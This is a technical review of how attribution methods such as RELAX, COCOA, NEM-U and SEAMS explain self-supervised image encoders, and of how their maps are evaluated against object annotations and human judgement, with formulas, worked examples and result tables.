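# Evaluating Interpretability Methods for Self-Supervised Models

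## Self-supervised encoders and the methods that explain them

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network learns from a task made from the data itself, such as matching two altered copies of one photograph. After training, researchers keep the encoder, the part of the network that turns an input into a list of numbers called a representation (many papers call it an embedding). Other programs then use the representation to classify, search or group images, often with far fewer labels than they would otherwise need.

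Attribution methods are meant to explain a trained network's output by scoring each part of an input, such as a pixel, for its influence on that output. The scores for one image form an attribution map. Researchers built most of these methods for classifiers, whose outputs have names such as "bird" or "car". The numbers in a representation have no names, so it is hard to say what an attribution method should explain, and harder still to test whether its map is right. Most published work on the problem concerns images, though Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) also explained an encoder of heart recordings in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*.

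### Training without labels

Take a photograph of two birds, a large one in the foreground and a small one behind it. SimCLR, a method that Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced, starts by making two "views" of it. Each view is a random crop, resized to the original dimensions, with distorted colours and some blur. The encoder $f$ turns each view into a representation $h$ of 2,048 numbers. A small second network, the projection head, then turns $h$ into a shorter vector $z$ of 128 numbers, and the training loss compares these shorter vectors. In a batch of $N$ photographs there are $2N$ views, and for two views $i$ and $j$ of the same photograph the loss is

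$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\cos$ is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss is low when the two views of the birds have similar vectors and the views of all other photographs have vectors that point in other directions. A batch of 8,192 photographs contains 16,382 of these other views. After training, researchers throw away the projection head and keep $f$.

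Other methods train the network on a different task. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) proposed SwAV, which sorts views into clusters and trains the network to predict the cluster assignment of one view from the representation of another. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduced DINO, in which a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's own. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes masked-image training, which hides random patches of the picture, typically 75% of it, and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. *DINOv3* (2025) lists DINOv2, Web-DINO and Franca as the strongest self-supervised encoders to compare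 with, but much of the work on explanation still uses the older SimCLR and SwAV.

None of these tasks ties a component of the representation to anything a user could name. In SimCLR, for example, shuffling the 2,048 components of $h$ and reordering the projection head's input weights to match leaves every value of the loss unchanged. Training therefore gives no reason to expect component 731 to mean "beak". More generally, Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that rotating the representation space preserves all distances and angles, so the axes are arbitrary.

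They also looked at disentangled autoencoders, which are designed so that each component tracks one factor, such as the position or size of a shape. The attribution maps of single components were still hard to interpret, and a component's map could change completely between two similar images. Stronger pressure to separate the factors did not reliably make the maps more distinct. As the pressure rose, the correlation between the maps of different components fell slightly on handwritten digits (a rank correlation of −0.15 with the pressure) but increased on a set of simple shapes (0.43). They suggest, plausibly, that two distinct components may depend on the same pixels because a network can use a shape's edges to determine both its position and its size.

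### Explanation targets

This difficulty does not arise with a classifier. Crabbé and van der Schaar give the example of an idealised model that estimates a prostate-cancer patient's probability of death with and without treatment. A doctor knows what the two probabilities and their difference mean, and can ask which inputs influenced each of them.

*Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of the idea. An attribution method explains a single number, called the explanation target. A function $\gamma$ computes this number from any input, with the model held fixed. The attribution method takes $\gamma$ and an image $x$ and returns one score per pixel. For a classifier, $\gamma$ is usually the probability of the predicted class. The simplest attribution method is the gradient $\nabla \gamma(x)$, which measures how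 fast that probability changes as each pixel changes.

An encoder outputs a vector, and researchers construct the target $\gamma$ from it in several ways, many of which work with more than one attribution method. The target determines what a map explains, and attribution methods differ in how they divide that target among the pixels.

### Similarity to the image's own representation

Label-free importance, the proposal of Crabbé and van der Schaar, explains the inner product between the representation of the image and the representation of a changed version of it:

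$$g_x(\tilde{x}) = \langle f(x), f(\tilde{x}) \rangle$$

The first factor, $f(x)$, stays constant, and only $\tilde{x}$ varies. The derivation starts from a classifier. One could make a map for every class, weight each map by the probability of its class, and add them up. If the attribution method is linear (the map of a sum equals the sum of the maps), a single map of the weighted sum gives the same result with much less computation. Label-free importance uses the same construction but replaces the class probabilities with the components of the representation. A component at zero, which usually means an inactive neuron, then adds nothing to the map.

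The construction preserves a property called completeness. An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the value of the target, less a constant. For label-free importance the value of the target at the image itself is the squared length of the representation, so the scores $b_i$ satisfy

$$\sum_i b_i = \lVert f(x) \rVert^2 - b_0$$

The constant $b_0$ depends on the attribution method. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a reference image $\bar{x}$ (often black) to $x$, it is $\langle f(x), f(\bar{x}) \rangle$. Suppose a toy encoder gives the bird photograph the representation (3, 4) and the black image (1, 0). The squared length is 25, the constant is 3, and the pixel scores must sum to 22. In full, the score of pixel $i$ is

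$$b_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial g_x}{\partial x_i}\big(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x})\big)\, dt$$

Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how they are distributed, so a map that put all 22 points on one corner of the sky would also be complete. The second property that Crabbé and van der Schaar prove is more useful here. Rotating the representation space does not change the scores, because rotations preserve inner products. Since the axes are arbitrary, any sensible explanation of the whole vector should have this property.

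When an image is compared with itself ($\tilde{x} = x$), the plain gradient of the inner product equals half the gradient of $\lVert f(x) \rVert^2$. The resulting map therefore shows how changing each pixel would affect the representation's length, but not what determines its direction. With cosine similarity as the target, the plain gradient is zero at every pixel because the similarity is already at its maximum. Methods that make large changes to the image, by following a path from a reference image or hiding parts of the picture, avoid these problems.

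RELAX hides parts of the picture. Wickstrøm, Trosten and colleagues (2021), in *RELAX*, generate thousands of random masks and measure how far the representation of each masked image has turned away from the original. Each mask starts as a grid of 7 by 7 cells, switched on or off at random. The program enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image and crops it at a random offset, which gives every pixel $(i,j)$ a value $M_{ij}$ between 0 (hidden) and 1 (visible). It then multiplies the image by the mask, so that hidden pixels become zero. Whatever replaces a removed region is the fill, and here the fill is zero. With $h$ for the original representation and $\bar{h}_n$ for the representation under mask $n$, the importance of a pixel is

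$$\bar{R}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \cos(h, \bar{h}_n)\, M_{ij}(n)$$

If the masks were strictly on or off, this score would be proportional to the average similarity between the original image and the masked images that leave the pixel visible. Pixels of the large bird score high because masked images that show the bird tend to stay close to the original. A patch of sky also gets a positive score, since some masks that show the sky also show the bird. Only the differences between pixels' scores are informative. Their sum has no useful meaning, unlike the sum of label-free importance scores.

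The average is an estimate, so its accuracy depends on the number of masks. Wickstrøm and colleagues use 3,000 and state that this keeps the error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. However, their own bound, $N \geq \ln(2/\delta)/(2t^2)$ for an error below $t$ with probability $1-\delta$, only guarantees an error below about 0.03 for 3,000 masks at that probability. Guaranteeing an error below 0.01 would take about 26,500 masks. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual errors may well be smaller.

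One of their illustrations is a photograph much like the one above. The RELAX maps for SimCLR, SwAV and an encoder trained with labels all emphasise the bird in front. The SimCLR map gives little weight to the bird behind it, while the other two give it more.

RELAX also comes with an estimate of its own uncertainty, the spread of the similarities around a pixel's importance:

$$\bar{U}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(\cos(h, \bar{h}_n) - \bar{R}_{ij}\big)^2 M_{ij}(n)$$

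The filtered version, U-RELAX, keeps $\bar{R}_{ij}$ where $\bar{U}_{ij}$ is below a threshold and sets the score to zero elsewhere. The threshold is the mean or median uncertainty of the image, times a constant the user chooses. In the paper's example, the filter removes the bird in the background.

This spread probably should not always be called uncertainty. When a pixel's effect on the representation depends on what else is visible, the similarities vary a great deal no matter how many masks one draws. That variation comes from the encoder and does not indicate that the map is wrong. The main experiments also use the median with a constant of 1, which deletes about half of the pixels from every map, however certain the map is as a whole.

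### Similarity to other images

Lin and colleagues point out that label-free importance and RELAX have nearly the same target. Both explain similarity to the image's own representation. Label-free importance measures it with the inner product, and RELAX uses the cosine, which is the inner product divided by the lengths of the two vectors. Lin and colleagues object that under both methods a pixel can score high for moving the representation towards the original from any direction, including from regions of the space that correspond to noise. They would prefer the user to specify what to compare the image with.

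Their method, COCOA, asks for two sets of images: a corpus $C$, which the image may resemble, and a foil $F$ of $m$ images, for contrast. The target is the average similarity to the corpus minus the average similarity to the foil:

$$\gamma(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \cos(f(x), f(c)) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{v \in F} \cos(f(x), f(v))$$

A pixel that raises both averages equally scores about zero. The paper's experiments usually use 100 images of one class as the corpus and 1,500 random training images as the foil. For a medical encoder, the corpus might be abnormal X-rays and the foil normal ones.

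Geometrically, $\gamma(x)$ measures how far the image's representation, scaled to length one, points along a fixed direction in the representation space. This direction is the mean of the scaled corpus representations minus the mean of the scaled foil representations. By choosing the corpus and the foil, the user in effect defines the named axis that the encoder lacks.

The drawback is that the explanation depends on the corpus and foil the user selects. If the corpus is bird photographs and the foil is random photographs, branches and leaves may score well, because they appear more often in pictures of birds. If the foil is photographs of trees without birds, they should not. Both maps are valid, but a reader has to know the foil to interpret them. Assembling a corpus of one class also requires some labels, which self-supervised training does not, though far fewer than a classifier needs.

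A comparison with another view of the same photograph needs no such selection. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, take an image $x$ and its mirror image $x'$ and explain

$$s = \cos(f(x), f(x'))$$

Methods such as SimCLR train the encoder to give two views of a photograph similar vectors, so this target is close to the training objective.

HiLRP divides $s$ among the pixels by layer-wise relevance propagation, a procedure that works backwards through the network. It starts with the full value of $s$ at the output and splits it among the units of the layer below, then splits those amounts in turn until it reaches the image. If unit $j$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to the total input $z_i$ of unit $i$, it receives the fraction $z_{ij}/z_i$ of that unit's relevance. The fractions for each unit $i$ add up to one, so the sum of relevance $R$ is the same in every layer:

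$$\sum_j R_j = s$$

This is the conservation rule, which is related to completeness but applies layer by layer. HiLRP adds rules that keep conservation valid in recent transformer designs, where earlier versions of the procedure failed.

The cosine stays the same when $f(x)$ becomes longer, and for any function with that property, the usual calculation, gradient times activation, sums to exactly zero. Nishankar and colleagues avoid this by treating the lengths in the cosine's denominator as constants. Pixel scores add up only roughly to the value being explained. In their tests on class scores from five transformer designs, the pixel scores summed to between 0.13 and 0.77 of the class score, where 1 would be exact.

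### Regions that are enough on their own

A different approach is to look for a small region that, by itself, gives nearly the same representation as the whole picture. NEM-U, by Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024), in *Finding NEM-U*, trains a second network to draw that region. The encoder stays frozen. The new network reads the encoder's intermediate layers and outputs a mask $m$ with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Its design follows the U-Net, a standard network for cutting images into segments. Write $a$ for the similarity between the full image and the part that the mask keeps, $\cos(f(x), f(x \odot m))$, where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Write $b$ for the similarity between the kept part and the rest, $\cos(f(x \odot m), f(x \odot (1-m)))$. The training loss for one image is then

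$$L = -\lambda_1 a + ab + \lambda_2 \lVert m \rVert_1$$

The first term rewards a mask that preserves the direction of the representation, and the last keeps the mask small. The middle term discourages half-transparent masks: if a bird shines through both the mask and its complement, the two parts have similar representations and the loss goes up. (This is the loss as the paper describes it in words. The signs in its printed equations turn the middle term into a reward, apparently by a slip.)

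Once trained, the second network produces a mask for a new image in a single pass, whereas RELAX needs thousands. The mask is a prediction based on what usually matters in the training photographs, so it can be wrong for an unusual image. The user can check it by running the encoder on the kept part of the image and computing $a$ directly. Møller and colleagues chose the weights $\lambda_1 = 1.5$ and $\lambda_2 = 1$ by looking at the resulting masks, so the masks' appearance partly reflects human taste.

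SEAMS, from Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, runs a fresh optimisation for each image instead, usually 2,000 steps. The user picks an output $q$ to preserve. The program then builds a composite image $\tilde{x}$, in which the pixels under the mask come from the original and the fill is a mixture of two copies of the same photograph, one heavily distorted and the other heavily blurred. It adjusts the mask to minimise

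$$\mathbb{E}_A \big[\lVert q(A(\tilde{x})) - q(x) \rVert^2\big] + \lambda\alpha$$

where $A$ is a mild random alteration, such as a small shift or rotation, and $\alpha$ is a budget that limits how much of the original may stay visible. Pixels compete for the budget: more mask in one place leaves less for the others.

Trędowicz and colleagues obtained different maps of the same photograph by changing only $q$. When they preserved the probability of a class, the mask highlighted the parts that distinguish that class. When they preserved the class token, a transformer's single-vector summary of the image, the mask was compact and covered the object. When they preserved the patch tokens, which describe the image piece by piece, the mask spread out across the object.

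Trędowicz and colleagues also insist on distinguishing regions that are sufficient from regions to which the output is sensitive. Suppose that either of the two birds alone would keep the summary vector nearly unchanged. The smallest sufficient mask shows only one bird, so a reader who took it for a map of importance would wrongly conclude that the other plays no part. They warn against that reading and add that a mask is sufficient only in combination with the fill they used.

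The table sets the methods side by side for the photograph of the two birds.

| Method | What it explains | What a high score means for a pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free importance | Inner product with the photograph's own representation | The pixel adds much to the inner product, counted from a reference image if the attribution method uses one |
| RELAX | Cosine similarity to the photograph's own representation, over random masks | Masked versions that show the pixel stay close to the original |
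| COCOA | Similarity to a corpus minus similarity to a foil | The pixel makes the photograph more like the chosen images than like the contrasting ones |
| NEM-U | Similarity between the photograph and the part under a mask | A trained network predicts that the pixel belongs to a small region that is enough |
| SEAMS | Distance between a chosen output before and after replacement of the rest | The pixel belongs to the smallest region found that preserves the output |
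| HiLRP | Similarity between the photograph and its mirror image | The pixel contributes to the match between the two |

Two maps of this photograph can therefore disagree and both be right. Anyone who ranks the methods on one scale has chosen which of these questions matters, often without stating that choice.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and the quality of the encoder

Even for one method and one target, it is easy to confuse an explanation's faithfulness with its plausibility. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), a paper about language models, distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. The paper's example is a program that learns to write explanations by imitating human ones. Its explanations will sound reasonable, but nothing connects them to the workings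 of the model they are supposed to explain. According to the paper, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when the explanation has legal consequences.

The third judgement is about the encoder. Researchers usually measure its quality with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train with labels on the encoder's frozen representations. Chen and colleagues report 76.5% accuracy for SimCLR on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This figure does not show which pixels the encoder uses, and Wickstrøm and colleagues note that two encoders with similar accuracy may rely on different features.

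A known weakness of SimCLR-style training shows how the three can diverge. Crops of one photograph tend to share the same colours, and Chen and colleagues found that a colour histogram is enough to tell images apart. They suspect that a network trained on crops alone exploits this shortcut. When they trained with any single type of alteration, the network matched the pairs almost perfectly, but its representations were still poor. If such an encoder recognised views of the bird photograph by the green of the leaves, a faithful map would cover the foliage, and most people would call it a bad explanation. They would prefer a map that crisply outlined the large bird, even though it would be false. The fault lies with the encoder, and a faithful map would reveal it.

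Readers can just as easily credit an attribution method for a good result that comes from the encoder. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that the internal attention patterns of a DINO encoder overlap with marked objects far better than those of the same kind of network trained with labels (45.9 against 27.3 on a standard overlap measure). An attribution method may well produce maps that fit the objects more closely when applied to the DINO encoder, even though the method itself is no better.

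The literature does not always distinguish agreement with people from faithfulness to the model. Wickstrøm and colleagues describe both their localisation scores, which measure overlap with objects that people have marked, and their faithfulness scores as "proxies for human evaluation". This description fits the localisation scores, but faithfulness scores should be proxies for the model's behaviour, which human approval cannot establish. Møller and colleagues are more careful and describe only the localisation scores as approximating agreement with people.

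People can mark where the birds are in an ordinary photograph, but nobody has an independent record of which pixels the encoder used, so an explanation can't be checked against ground truth. Nishankar and colleagues observe that researchers have to rely on substitute criteria, which often conflict.

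## Comparison with object annotations and human judgement

One substitute criterion is how well an attribution map agrees with where people have marked the objects in an image. VOC and COCO, two large collections of everyday photographs, come with boxes or outlines that people drew around objects of certain types. A localisation score measures how much a map overlaps with these boxes or outlines. The scores take little compute and need no new labels, which probably explains much of their popularity.

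### Four ways to score the overlap

Let $G$ be the set of pixels inside the marked region and $a_i$ the score that the map gives to pixel $i$. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) introduced the pointing game, which uses only the highest-scoring pixel. The map counts as a hit if that pixel lies in $G$, and the result for a dataset is the percentage of hits. Top-k intersection is the share of the $k$ highest-scoring pixels that lie in $G$, where the experimenter fixes $k$.

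Relevance rank accuracy does the same but sets $k$ to the number of pixels in $G$, so that a perfect map scores 1 whatever the size of the object. Relevance mass accuracy ignores the order of the pixels and adds up their scores. With $T$ for the set of the $|G|$ highest-scoring pixels,

$$\text{rank} = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{mass} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} \max(a_i, 0)}{\sum_{i} \max(a_i, 0)}$$

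Suppose the photograph of the two birds had only 4 by 4 pixels. The box of the large bird fills four of them, and the small bird takes up one in the top right corner. A map of this image might look as follows, with the pixels of the birds in bold:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 & 3 & \mathbf{3} \\ \mathbf{9} & \mathbf{8} & 4 & 3 \\ \mathbf{7} & \mathbf{5} & 6 & 3 \\ 3 & 2 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The highest score, 9, lies on the large bird, so the pointing game records a hit. With $k = 3$, the top pixels score 9, 8 and 7 and all lie on the birds, so top-k intersection is 1. Relevance rank uses the top five pixels because the birds cover five. These score 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the 6 lies on the background, so relevance rank is 4/5, or 0.8. The scores on the birds add up to 32 and those of the whole image to 64, so relevance mass is 0.5. The map gives the small bird very little relevance, but neither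 the pointing game nor top-k intersection reflects this.

Random scores would average 5/16, or 0.31, on any of the four measures, because the birds cover 5 of the 16 pixels. A localisation score therefore means little without knowing how much of the picture the marked region covers. Relevance mass also depends on where the map's zero is set. Subtracting 2 from every pixel's score in the example above keeps the pixels in the same order but raises the mass from 0.5 to 22/32, or 0.69. This matters for RELAX, because only the differences between its scores are informative.

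### One region for all objects

Zhang and colleagues designed the pointing game for classifiers, with one map for each named class. One of their photographs shows an elephant and a zebra, and their basic map for "elephant" also highlights the zebra. Under the original rules, a map for "elephant" that peaks on the zebra counts as a miss.

An encoder does not predict classes, so Wickstrøm and colleagues merge the boxes or outlines of all the objects in an image into a single region, as do Møller and colleagues for NEM-U. A map of the representation scores a hit if it peaks on any of the objects. Merging is almost unavoidable with these datasets, but it makes the target larger and the test easier. In a crowded photograph, the region may take up most of the picture. The test also can no longer show whether a method tells one object from another, which was the purpose of the original pointing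 game.

The evaluation of RELAX used 1,000 random images from each of VOC and COCO. It tested three ResNet-50 encoders, one trained with labels, one with SimCLR and one with SwAV. The main comparison method was saliency, computed as the gradient of each component of the representation with respect to the pixels, averaged over all components. The table gives percentages, with COCO first and VOC second.

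| Score and method | Trained with labels | SimCLR | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, saliency | 67.1 / 82.8 | 59.9 / 75.9 | 60.0 / 76.3 |
| Pointing game, RELAX | 72.6 / 86.6 | 68.7 / 85.2 | 67.8 / 84.7 |
| Pointing game, U-RELAX | 72.1 / 86.4 | 68.6 / 85.0 | 66.7 / 84.1 |
| Relevance rank, saliency | 46.8 / 59.5 | 41.2 / 53.6 | 40.9 / 53.4 |
| Relevance rank, RELAX | 56.4 / 70.2 | 54.2 / 69.8 | 52.4 / 69.1 |
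| Relevance rank, U-RELAX | 52.4 / 64.7 | 50.7 / 63.3 | 46.2 / 59.5 |

The paper's preprint has the two dataset labels swapped, so the 68.7 and 59.9 for SimCLR appear under VOC. This looks like a mistake, which a later version corrected. Møller and colleagues ran RELAX on the same kind of encoder and obtained a relevance rank of 0.709 on VOC, close to the 69.8 in the table and far from 54.2.

RELAX beats saliency in every column. Wickstrøm and colleagues repeated each experiment three times and report spreads of a few tenths of a point. Saliency has a spread of zero, so the three runs must have used the same images, and the reported spreads therefore reflect only the randomness of the masks. With 1,000 images, a hit rate of about 69% has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points from the choice of images alone. The gap of 8.8 points between RELAX and saliency for SimCLR on COCO is well beyond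 that, but the gap of 0.1 between RELAX and U-RELAX is well within it.

On relevance rank, though, U-RELAX falls several points behind RELAX. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that it removes uncertain pixels near the edges of large marked regions, which might please a human viewer but lowers the score. Another, simpler reason is that U-RELAX sets about half of the pixels to zero, so if the marked region is larger than what remains, the last pixels counted are ranked arbitrarily.

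### Rankings and masks

The same difficulty affects NEM-U more severely, because its training pushes mask values towards 0 and 1. Møller and colleagues tested it on 1,000 images from each dataset and added a fourth encoder, a vision transformer trained with DINO. They trained the mask network on separate images, 2,501 from VOC and 10,000 from COCO.

| Encoder and dataset | Rank, RELAX | Rank, NEM-U | Mass, RELAX | Mass, NEM-U |
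|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with labels, VOC | 0.719 | 0.691 | 0.599 | 0.823 |
| Trained with labels, COCO | 0.689 | 0.644 | 0.556 | 0.697 |
| DINO, VOC | 0.761 | 0.738 | 0.642 | 0.749 |
| DINO, COCO | 0.725 | 0.638 | 0.592 | 0.688 |
| SwAV, VOC | 0.721 | 0.686 | 0.589 | 0.736 |
| SwAV, COCO | 0.685 | 0.582 | 0.544 | 0.641 |
| SimCLR, VOC | 0.709 | 0.692 | 0.612 | 0.710 |
| SimCLR, COCO | 0.665 | 0.562 | 0.561 | 0.656 |

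RELAX leads on relevance rank in all eight rows, and NEM-U leads on relevance mass in all eight. This reversal suggests that the scores reflect the format of the map. The small image of the birds shows how this can happen. Suppose a mask gives 1 to the three pixels that score 9, 8 and 7 in the graded map, and 0 to everything else. The two maps agree about which pixels matter most, but they get different scores. All of the mask's mass lies on the birds, so its relevance mass is 1, twice that of the graded map. Relevance rank uses the top five pixels, but after the first three, the mask's remaining thirteen are tied at zero. Its relevance rank is therefore between 0.6 and 1, depending on how the program breaks the tie, with an average of 0.66, compared with 0.8 for the graded map.

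Real NEM-U masks have intermediate values, so exact ties are rarer, but the loss does little to make the order of those values meaningful. Møller and colleagues describe a NEM-U mask as an unordered set of pixels. They say that relevance rank favours ranked maps and relevance mass favours sets, and they know of no measure that compares the two fairly. Turning the ranked map into a set would require a cut-off, and the result would depend on the cut-off.

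NEM-U's results also depend on the weights in its loss. The NEM-U paper tests nine combinations for each encoder and dataset and concludes that the method is robust to the choice. For SimCLR on VOC, however, the relevance mass ranges from 0.534 to 0.762, and four of the nine combinations fall below RELAX's 0.612. NEM-U's lead on its better score therefore depends partly on tuning.

Neither paper's localisation results include random maps, but the nine-way comparison may suggest what they would have scored. On COCO, five of its runs, across two encoders, ended with a relevance mass between 0.439 and 0.443. A mask with the same value at every pixel would score exactly the share of the image that the boxes cover, so these runs may well have collapsed into such masks. If so, chance on COCO is about 0.44, and Saliency, at 0.459 for SimCLR, barely exceeds it.

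### When the encoder uses the background

The more basic problem is that an encoder need not rely on the objects people mark. It might recognise the bird photograph by the leaves in it, for example. Classifiers use backgrounds too, but their training rewards them for separating named objects.

There is evidence that self-supervised encoders use context. Møller and colleagues measured how similar an encoder's representation remains to the original when it sees only the region NEM-U keeps, and when it sees only the rest. For SimCLR on VOC, the kept region covers 21% of the image and gives a cosine similarity of 0.90, while the rest, which NEM-U treats as unimportant, gives 0.93. On COCO, the similarities are 0.82 for the 6% that NEM-U keeps and 0.96 for the other 94%. A large region will usually preserve more than a small one, so these comparisons favour the discarded regions. But for the DINO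 encoder on VOC, the discarded 61% of the image gives a similarity of only 0.68, which suggests that area alone does not explain SimCLR's high figures. In its opening illustration, the paper describes SimCLR and SwAV as looking at both the object and the background.

Laina, Asano and Vedaldi (2022), in *Measuring the Interpretability of Unsupervised Representations via Quantized Reverse Probing*, reached a similar conclusion without attribution maps. They used lists of labelled concepts to predict how an encoder groups images. For most of the encoders they examined, adding scene or material labels to the ImageNet labels improved the prediction almost as much as adding more object labels. With MoCo-v2, a relative of SimCLR, objects added 2.4 points, scenes 2.1 and materials 2.0. With the newer MoCo-v3, the gains were 1.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so dependence on context seems to vary considerably between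 encoders.

If an encoder relied on the leaves rather than the annotated object, a faithful map would score close to zero on all four localisation measures. An object detector could get perfect scores by drawing the boxes without ever running the encoder, and its map would be the same for SimCLR, SwAV and a network with random weights. Localisation scores therefore neither establish nor refute faithfulness. Test images in which the experimenter knows which region should matter, such as grids of several pictures, avoid some of this problem, but VOC and COCO contain ordinary photographs.

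### Methods and encoders in the same table

Readers can use tables like the two above to compare methods down a column and encoders along a row. Wickstrøm and colleagues do both. They conclude that RELAX outperforms saliency, and they take the higher scores of the encoder trained with labels as a sign that label information is useful for these scores.

The two conclusions rest on different assumptions. Ranking methods by localisation assumes that the encoder relies on the objects, since otherwise the better map might be the one with less overlap. Ranking encoders by how far they rely on objects assumes that the maps are faithful. The table can't establish either assumption. For example, an encoder that draws 60% of its information from the objects and gets a perfectly faithful map would have a relevance mass of about 0.6. So would an encoder that draws 90% from them but gets a map that misses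 a third of that contribution.

In Møller and colleagues' results, the ranking of encoders changes with the method. RELAX gives the DINO encoder a higher relevance mass on VOC than the encoder trained with labels (0.642 against 0.599), while NEM-U reverses the order (0.749 against 0.823). The two methods therefore lead to opposite conclusions about which encoder attends more to objects, even with the same images and metric. Even a consistent difference could have come from the network architecture, because the DINO encoder is a transformer and the other is a ResNet-50.

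### Which map people prefer

One defence of localisation scores is that they were meant to stand in for human judgement, not to measure faithfulness. Wickstrøm and colleagues treat them that way, and their small study with people makes it possible to test the claim.

Thirteen people, some with knowledge of machine learning and some without, looked at 10 images from VOC. For each image, they had to pick one of six maps shown in random order: RELAX, U-RELAX, three kinds of saliency and random noise. Of the 130 votes, RELAX received 79, U-RELAX 29, plain saliency 9, guided saliency 8, smoothed saliency 4 and the noise 1. Random guessing would have given the noise about 22 votes, so the participants were paying attention.

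This order broadly matches relevance rank, which puts RELAX first, U-RELAX second and the three kinds of saliency close together behind them. The pointing game matches less well, because it scores RELAX and U-RELAX almost equally, while people chose RELAX more than twice as often as U-RELAX. This modestly supports using relevance rank as a stand-in for human preference, but three of the five real methods are nearly tied, so there are few differences to predict.

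The wording of the question also made agreement likely. Participants had to choose the map closest to how they would explain the important content of the image, and deciding what is important in a photograph is much like drawing boxes around its objects. The question did not mention the encoder, so even if an encoder ignored a bird in the image, participants would still tend to choose the map that highlighted the bird. The study therefore measures plausibility, and does so reasonably well for its size.

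Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that their study used few images and participants, that most participants came from one country and a narrow age range, and that participants had to choose exactly one map even when they liked several or none. Some participants said they disagreed with most of the maps for certain images. Others preferred RELAX when saliency pointed to the same object, because saliency picked out edges. This preference is about how the maps look, and simply blurring the saliency maps might have changed their votes.

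Laina, Fong and Vedaldi (2020), in *Quantifying Learnability and Describability of Visual Concepts Emerging in Representation Learning*, object to this kind of study in general. They cite work showing that some attribution methods that people usually prefer for their appearance describe the network inaccurately. They think studies should treat people as learners and measure their success, instead of recording their preferences.

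### What people can predict

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, tested on a large scale whether a person who has studied an explanation can predict what the encoder will do with a new image.

Colin and colleagues studied single features, unlike the RELAX and NEM-U studies. A feature here is a direction in the encoder's internal activations. To find these directions, they trained a sparse autoencoder for each encoder, a second network that rewrites every activation as a combination of 38 directions out of several thousand, in the hope that each direction stands for one concept. They then took 559 ImageNet photographs, each from a different broad category, and for each selected the three features that contributed most to a linear classifier's decision. This gave 1,677 trials per encoder and about 6,000 distinct features across six vision transformers.

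In each trial the participant sees a synthetic picture that strongly activates the feature, nine photographs that do the same, and nine heatmaps that show where it is active in them. Then comes a new photograph, and the participant clicks where the feature should be active. Colin and colleagues score the click against a heatmap of the new image. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share of pixels below the heatmap's average. The score is

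$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\, p/p_\mu & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[4pt] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 70% of the pixels lie below the average. A click on a pixel that ranks above 85% of the others is halfway between the average and the maximum rank, so it scores 0.75.

The formula is meant to set chance at 0.5 for every feature so that encoders can be compared, but it does so only approximately. Random clicks would score $0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, which is 0.40 in the example and equals 0.5 only when half of the pixels lie below the average. Features that are active in a small area tend to have a high $p_\mu$ and so a lower chance level. This puts encoders with such features at a disadvantage, yet they scored best.

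In an earlier design, participants saw some images that strongly activated a feature and others that barely did, then chose which of two further images activated it. When Colin and colleagues replaced the strong examples with nearly uninformative ones, participants still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could rule out an answer without understanding the feature, so raw accuracy can overstate understanding. Earlier work had reported 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. Subtracting the scores achieved without useful examples leaves about 23 points for the ResNet-50 and 26 for the transformer, which reverses their order.

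The main study collected more than 15,000 responses. The analysis used about 13,400 of them, from the 377 participants who passed the attention and practice checks. Two of the encoders were trained on class labels. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are self-supervised in the strict sense, while CLIP and SigLIP were trained on images paired with text. The table gives the median score for the clicks in percent. Colin and colleagues used two attribution methods, RISE and HSIC, to produce the heatmaps for scoring.

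| Encoder | Training | Scored with RISE | Scored with HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Class labels | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Class labels | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | Images and text | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | Images and text | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | Self-supervised | 71.0 | 64.9 |

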